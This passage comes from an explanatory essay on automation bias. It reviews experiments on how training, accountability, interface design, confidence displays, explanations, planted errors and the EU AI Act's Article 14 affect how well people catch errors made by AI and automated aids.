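| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

Experiencing failures in training reduced omission errors on the first unreported fault more than any other measure described here, whereas Skitka's briefing did not reduce them. The groups were tiny, but a difference between 80% and 18% is unlikely to be chance. By the second unreported fault, the difference had almost gone, because the students whose training had been trouble-free had by then seen the aid fail. The training therefore gave people no permanent advantage over their colleagues in monitoring, but it let them have their first failure in a classroom, where nobody depended on the outcome.

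This training did not make students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and when the tool gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of all students followed it. Their trust was reasonable from their point of view, since every diagnosis they had seen in training was right. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge a tool's functions separately, so training has to include failures of each one. A radiologist who trains on an AI's false alarms may therefore not learn to look for the cancers it leaves unmarked.

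More checking can also prevent only the errors that come from not checking. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one relevant reading. Students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. These results suggest that training could help if it increases checking. But in the later Berlin experiment with 56 students, most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. If most errors at work happen that way, most would still occur even if a hospital persuaded its staff to open every reading.

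### Making people accountable

In the 1998 cockpit experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable, so that they expected to answer to someone for what they did, and found no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots already answer for every flight they make, so the experiment may have added little accountability. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

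Accountability had more effect on students, who arrive without that responsibility. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which they made 181 participants accountable for different things. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as tracking, did not reduce these errors.

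Accountability might have worked here only by telling people which goal mattered and giving them a reason to try harder. If so, a clear instruction to put accuracy first, or a bonus for accuracy, might have had the same effect. The results fit this explanation well. People who must answer for their tracking will watch the target more closely, which, on the attention account, leaves less attention for checking the aid. To test whether accountability itself matters, an experiment would need a group with the same goal and incentive but nobody to answer to.

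The experiment also helps test whether people check less because they feel they share responsibility with the machine. Skitka's earlier study found that students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, but they may have said so because they had noticed how much they were relying on it. The 181-person experiment is better evidence because the researchers varied responsibility themselves. But if effort and goals explain the result, it does not show that people had been treating the aid as a colleague.

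*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 undergraduates had to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Their aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People with the worse aid made more errors overall, but this difference disappeared among accountable participants, probably because they followed less of the bad advice. It could also have disappeared because accountable people with the better aid did worse, perhaps by rejecting good advice. The four groups, of about 13 people each, are too small to support a firm conclusion.

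The invoice example shows what accountability would have to achieve at work. The clerk catches 80% of errors, the tool gets 1% of invoices wrong, and each check costs her $5 worth of time. If a missed error costs her only an awkward conversation that she would pay $100 to avoid, checking is not worth her while. For her to check, the personal cost of a missed error has to exceed

$5 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $625

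This is less than the $1,000 the firm loses, so a penalty no larger than that loss could make her behave as the firm wants. Suppose her manager also holds her accountable for speed, so that five minutes of checking feels twice as burdensome. The threshold then rises to $1,250. In a workplace that measures both errors and output, the second measure may cancel the effect of the first, much as accountability for tracking failed to improve checking.

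With the better tool, which gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, the penalty would have to reach $1,250 to make the clerk check, even without any pressure for speed. The firm would then lose money, because checking this tool's work costs more than it saves. Stronger accountability is therefore not always an improvement, even when it reduces errors.

It also matters which errors people have to answer for. A radiologist who could be sued for missing an aneurysm but not for ordering an unnecessary scan has good reason to follow up every false alarm. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to do so. Formal responsibility can also be too remote to matter, as it was for the accountants at AccComp.

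### Practice without the tool

Working without the tool from time to time is a common suggestion for maintaining skills, and Bainbridge recommended it in 1983. It is a sensible response to deskilling, but there is less reason to expect it to reduce complacency. Bahner and colleagues' students had just spent four hours finding faults by hand, yet about three-quarters still followed an aid's wrong diagnosis a session later. In the Berlin experiment with 56 students, nearly everyone without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so most of those who accepted the aid's wrong answer could presumably have found the right one themselves.

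Hand flying also gives pilots no practice in noticing that an engaged autopilot is flying to the wrong place. To practice that, they would need to train with an autopilot that makes errors without warning while other duties compete for their attention.

*Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a paper from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, says that a 1996 report led by the US Federal Aviation Administration had already identified reliance on automation as a potential risk. The paper adds that many of the people in charge of training did not fully understand the cognitive side of human limitations. An instructor who thinks of complacency as laziness will probably lecture trainees about diligence. Such a lecture is close to the order to verify, which had no detectable effect on Skitka's students.

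### How long training lasts, and who gets it

Most of these experiments tested people within hours of training them. In Bahner and colleagues' test, the extra monitoring did not fade over the first nine faults, but those faults spanned only about an hour. Guo and Yang's model of trust suggests that the effect of training on trust might shrink with later use. If, as before, a failure counts five times as much as a success, a trainee who sees the tool fail in two of ten practice cases ends training with a trust level of 9/20, or 0.45, while one who sees ten successes ends with 0.92. After another 100 cases without a failure, the first trainee is at 0.91 and the second at 0.99.

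So the trained person at first trusts a good tool far too little, and then most of the training's effect wears off. Using fewer staged failures would reduce the initial distrust, but it would also make the lasting effect smaller. In practice, the effect might fade faster, because people know that an instructor arranged the failures and may not trust the real tool less because of them. Or it might last longer, if people remember a particular way the tool fails rather than a general level of trust.

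One later experiment did leave a week between training and testing. Some people trained with an aid that missed faults, and others with one that misdiagnosed them. Differences in trust from the training disappeared during the three-hour test. But people who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, much like the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. Trainers running a refresher would not have noticed this tendency if they had only asked staff how much they trusted the tool.

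In a workplace with high turnover, the timing of training may matter more than its content. Employers often train everyone when a new system arrives, as the installer did for the Royal Majesty's original officers. If 20% of staff leave each year, only about half of those trained will remain after three years, and about a third after five. Newcomers then learn from colleagues and by using a tool that nearly always works, as the ship's second officer did.

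Training each person on arrival avoids this. Suppose a plant has 50 operators and each newcomer meets one unreported fault in the first year. At the rates in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, training with staged failures would prevent about 0.6 missed faults per newcomer. That is one or two a year at 5% turnover and about six at 20%. These estimates extrapolate far from a small laboratory result, and a newcomer may not meet a real failure until long after the training has worn off. But because the benefit comes from each person's first failure, workplaces with higher turnover have more to gain from the training.

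Trainers also need to know which failures to stage. Experience with one kind of failure does little to prepare people for another, so a generic demonstration that AI can be wrong is probably much less useful than a dozen real cases that this hospital's system got wrong. Veterans are the staff most likely to remember these cases, and somebody has to collect the cases before the veterans leave. When the maker updates the tool, some of the cases will no longer be relevant, and at first nobody will have seen the new failures.

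## Does the design of the interface reduce complacency?

An employer has to train each newcomer, but a change to a tool's interface reaches everyone who uses it, including someone on their first day. If it works, good design could therefore protect a workplace with high turnover against complacency more cheaply than training does. Several tested designs do help people catch more of a tool's errors, but usually people either take longer or also reject more of its good advice.

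### How much the tool decides

An aid can describe a problem and leave the response to the person, or it can recommend an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two in a simulator study of ice on aircraft. Ice can make either the wing or the tail stall, and the pilot has to know which because the two require nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, and the aids were right 70% of the time.

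Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of icing encounters. Those with an aid stalled in 18% when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. If q is the share of encounters in which the aid is wrong, it reduces stalls overall only if

18% × (1 − q) + 89% × q < 30%

which means that q has to be below about 17%. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the same calculation gives a stall rate of about 39%, so the pilots would have been safer without the aids. Skitka's students had a similar threshold, at about one event in five.

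Wrong commands did somewhat more harm than wrong status displays, and both did the most harm when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But a follow-up did not replicate the difference between the displays, and the original result was already uncertain because each group had only nine pilots. Pilots can also act on commands faster, which matters because a pilot who is about to stall may not have time to work out a response from a diagram.

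Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported better support for the idea in 2007. Eighteen people played a military simulation in which they matched friendly units to enemy targets. One aid organized the relevant information, and three others recommended a choice in different ways. When the aids were usually right, a wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When the aids were less reliable, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. Perhaps people who still have to make the choice are more likely to notice wrong information as they decide.

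In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) uses the phrase "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" to describe a general pattern: the more of the work automation does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues supports both claims. It also found that people knew less about the situation when automation did more, but Wickens calls that effect weak and notes that a correlation does not establish the cause.

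He illustrates the pattern with an experiment in which people moved a simulated robotic arm around hazards, using three camera views. They steered it by hand, steered it with a line that showed the right path, or watched an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly in training and for the first six trials, then guided the arm towards a table on the seventh. People performed best with the autopilot while it worked, but worst with it when it failed. The line alone also improved routine performance, and did little harm when it was wrong.

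The pattern has exceptions. In the first Berlin experiment, an aid that carried out the repairs misled no more students than one that only named the fault. Giving the tool less to do also limits the damage when it fails but loses some of its benefit every day, which isn't worthwhile if failures are very rare or not very harmful.

Wickens hopes to avoid this trade-off by keeping the recommendation and showing people the data behind it. He reports a study in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring the aircraft into conflict with another one. Half the participants also had a side view of the aircraft's heights, which a normal radar screen does not show. This group handled the first failure much better than the others, and routine traffic slightly better.

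This result is encouraging, and it came from people who knew the work. But the display happened to show exactly what was wrong with the advice, and designers cannot always predict which data will expose a failure. People can also miss failures when the data is in view, as they did in the 1997 experiment, where the gauges lay directly over their tracking display.

### Showing how sure the tool is

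A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell which of its answers to doubt. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

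Such a display can help more when the tool's confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, an AI judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative and got eight wrong. Seven of those eight were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence, and the counts were the same for a set of 50 book reviews. Someone who checked only those 25 would have had a chance to catch seven of the eight errors with half the effort. The eighth would probably become harder to catch, because the AI's high confidence gives the reader a reason to skip it. The AI's raw confidence scores were also a poor guide to its accuracy, and the researchers had to correct them before showing them to anyone.

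People also have to notice the display. The officers of the Royal Majesty overlooked the two labels on the GPS receiver that showed its position could no longer be trusted.

A simpler approach is to tell people about a tool's limits before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 members of the British public, who each saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The screen showed a score for how likely melanoma was and a separate reliability score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training images. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11.

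Participants received one of five introductions to the AI. Some saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's answer. Only this introduction reliably affected how well people's trust matched the AI's performance, and only when they judged individual predictions. The particular 15 cases a person saw had a considerably larger effect.

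Calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never learned which predictions were correct. Ventura and colleagues measured only what participants thought of the predictions. They never had participants accept or reject a diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether disclosing a tool's limits would reduce over-reliance.

### Explanations

A tool can also give reasons for its answers, in the hope that people will notice bad reasons and reject the wrong answers that come with them. Bansal and colleagues tested this with about 100 online workers in each condition. Some judged reviews, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers were alone, so they could not do well just by copying it. Everyone with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some were also given reasons. For reviews, the AI highlighted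 the words that had most influenced it, and for the law school questions, it presented a short argument written by a person.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When an explanation was added, they were right 88% of the time, and explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. People who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law school questions they did worse when it was wrong. It seems the explanations made the AI's answer more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

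To counteract this, one design also presented the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence in its first was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

Clinicians do not seem to be much better protected. In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues reported an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in hospital patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, which could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement could be due to chance.

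Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

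Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task, which gives people little reason to check. For example, to judge whether the highlighted words represent a review fairly, you have to read the review. Explanations should help only when they make checking much easier than doing the work alone.

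They tested this by asking 340 online workers to find the right exit out of four in a series of mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the participants, it also drew its route through the maze, and whenever it was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Drawing the route made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares or, contrary to the researchers' expectations, in those of 25 by 25. It reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, which are slow to solve, though people can still follow a line fairly quickly until it crosses a wall.

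In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when people earned more money for a correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. Both results also follow from the formula for when checking is worthwhile, because a clearer explanation makes checking easier and a bonus means that a person loses more money by making an error.

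In the invoice example, the better tool got five invoices in every 1,000 wrong, and each check saved the firm an average of $4 but cost $5. Suppose the tool now marks where on the invoice it found each amount, so that a check costs only $1 of the clerk's time and is worthwhile again. The clerk catches four of the five errors, and the combined cost of checks and errors falls from $5,000 to $2,000 per 1,000 invoices. But if the marks look so convincing that the clerk notices only 20% of the errors instead of 80%, each check saves just the $1 it costs.

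A maze is an unusually favourable case because a drawn route that never crosses a wall proves that the exit is right. Highlighted words or a coloured patch on an X-ray show what influenced the AI, but not whether it is right. A link to a source is closer to the maze route, since a reader can check whether the source supports the claim, but the reader still has to open it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

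People who have already formed their own answer can compare it with the tool's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea along with two other ways of making people think. They analysed results from 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

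Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
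|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. On the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. On the meals the AI got wrong, people using the forcing designs were still right much less often than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

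Some participants who saw the suggestion immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low. They did no better than those who saw only the suggestion, so the benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found among pilots does not carry over to every task.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people who had to think first also rejected more good advice. On the meals the AI got right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%, as roughly estimated from the figures. With an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, a 19-point gain on the bad advice slightly outweighs a 5-point loss on the good. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved in the same way, forcing them to think first would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. A design that helps with a mediocre tool could therefore do harm with an excellent one. Forcing people to think first makes most sense where following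 a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Designs that make people think also slow them down. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to a list of 100 scans. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that, in these results, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose a tool by asking staff which version they preferred could easily end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

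Deciding before seeing the advice does not always protect doctors from following wrong advice either. In the Swedish ear study, every participant diagnosed each photograph before seeing any advice, yet the most experienced doctors still gave up nearly half of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether those doctors would have given up more right answers if they had not decided first. Participants also saw the photographs in a different order the second time, and may not have remembered their original diagnoses.

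### Handing back control and planting errors

Another approach is to interrupt the automation from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation as in the 1993 experiment, where an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, everyone missed many of the routine's failures. Some participants then had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the routine took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than before.

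This worked both when everyone got the gauges back and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did. A designer could therefore limit the extra work to people who need it, if the system can measure how well they are monitoring. The benefit may come from breaking up a long period of unchanging automation, much as automation with varying reliability kept people more alert in the 1993 study.

It is unclear how long the improvement lasts, because the experiment took only three half-hour sessions. Handing control back to the operator also adds work, and in some jobs it would be dangerous. A trainee who has only ever worked with the tool may not be able to take over at all, so as such trainees replace veterans, a workplace may have to teach them to do the job by hand before it can use this design.

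A system can also test its users by planting errors. Airports already do something similar when they X-ray baggage, using software called threat image projection that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The software tells the screener it was a test when she reports the picture, or immediately after she misses it. The airport learns how well each screener is doing, and the screener sees threats she might otherwise never see in her career.

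People are more likely to miss threats when threats are rare. In a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. Much of the effect of rarity came from people becoming less ready to say that a target was present. More frequent targets therefore lead to more false alarms, and planting errors in an AI tool's output would probably lead users to reject more of its good advice.

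Planted errors could also change the incentives of the clerk in the invoice example. The original tool got 10 invoices in every 1,000 wrong, and checking was more trouble for her than the awkward conversations it prevented. If her manager planted another 53 errors in every 1,000 invoices and she had the same conversation about each one she missed, checking would be worth her while. But someone would have to create those 53 convincing errors and make sure none of them led to a payment. In a hospital, a planted error that stayed in a patient's record could do more harm than the complacency it was meant to reduce.

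In its experiment with coding agents, Anthropic planted a dangerous command in testers' work purely for measurement. Even if planting errors did nothing for vigilance, managers could use it to measure how many of a tool's mistakes their current staff catch, a figure they otherwise lack, and to see whether it falls when veterans leave. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones, though, since training with one kind of failure did little to prepare people for another.

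### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates some of these design choices. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The company that develops such a system must design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

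The article also mentions automation bias by name. It requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

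Article 14 does not prescribe or rank interface designs, so a developer could show the system's confidence, make users decide first or display the underlying data. The minimum needed to keep overseers "aware" is also unclear. A paragraph in the manual might count, but the experiments give little reason to expect much from it. Students given Skitka's briefing on automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, but a similar briefing had no effect on professional aircrews.

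The article also sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors its overseers should catch. A developer can report that the AI is 95% accurate and that the screen has an override button without anyone measuring how often people press it when they should. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, argue that a clinical evaluation should compare the existing diagnostic process with and without AI, including how clinicians interpret the output and what they then decide. Such a test would show whether oversight works in practice, especially if it included cases where the AI is wrong.

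Article 26 of the Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not specify how to maintain that competence as staff change. A firm might meet the requirement easily in the first year, when its overseers still remember doing the work themselves, and find it much harder ten years later.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Separate confirmation should work better than having two people share a screen, as Skitka's pairs did. But both people still judge the same match, so if the system has picked out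 a stranger who looks very like the suspect, they are likely to make the same mistake.
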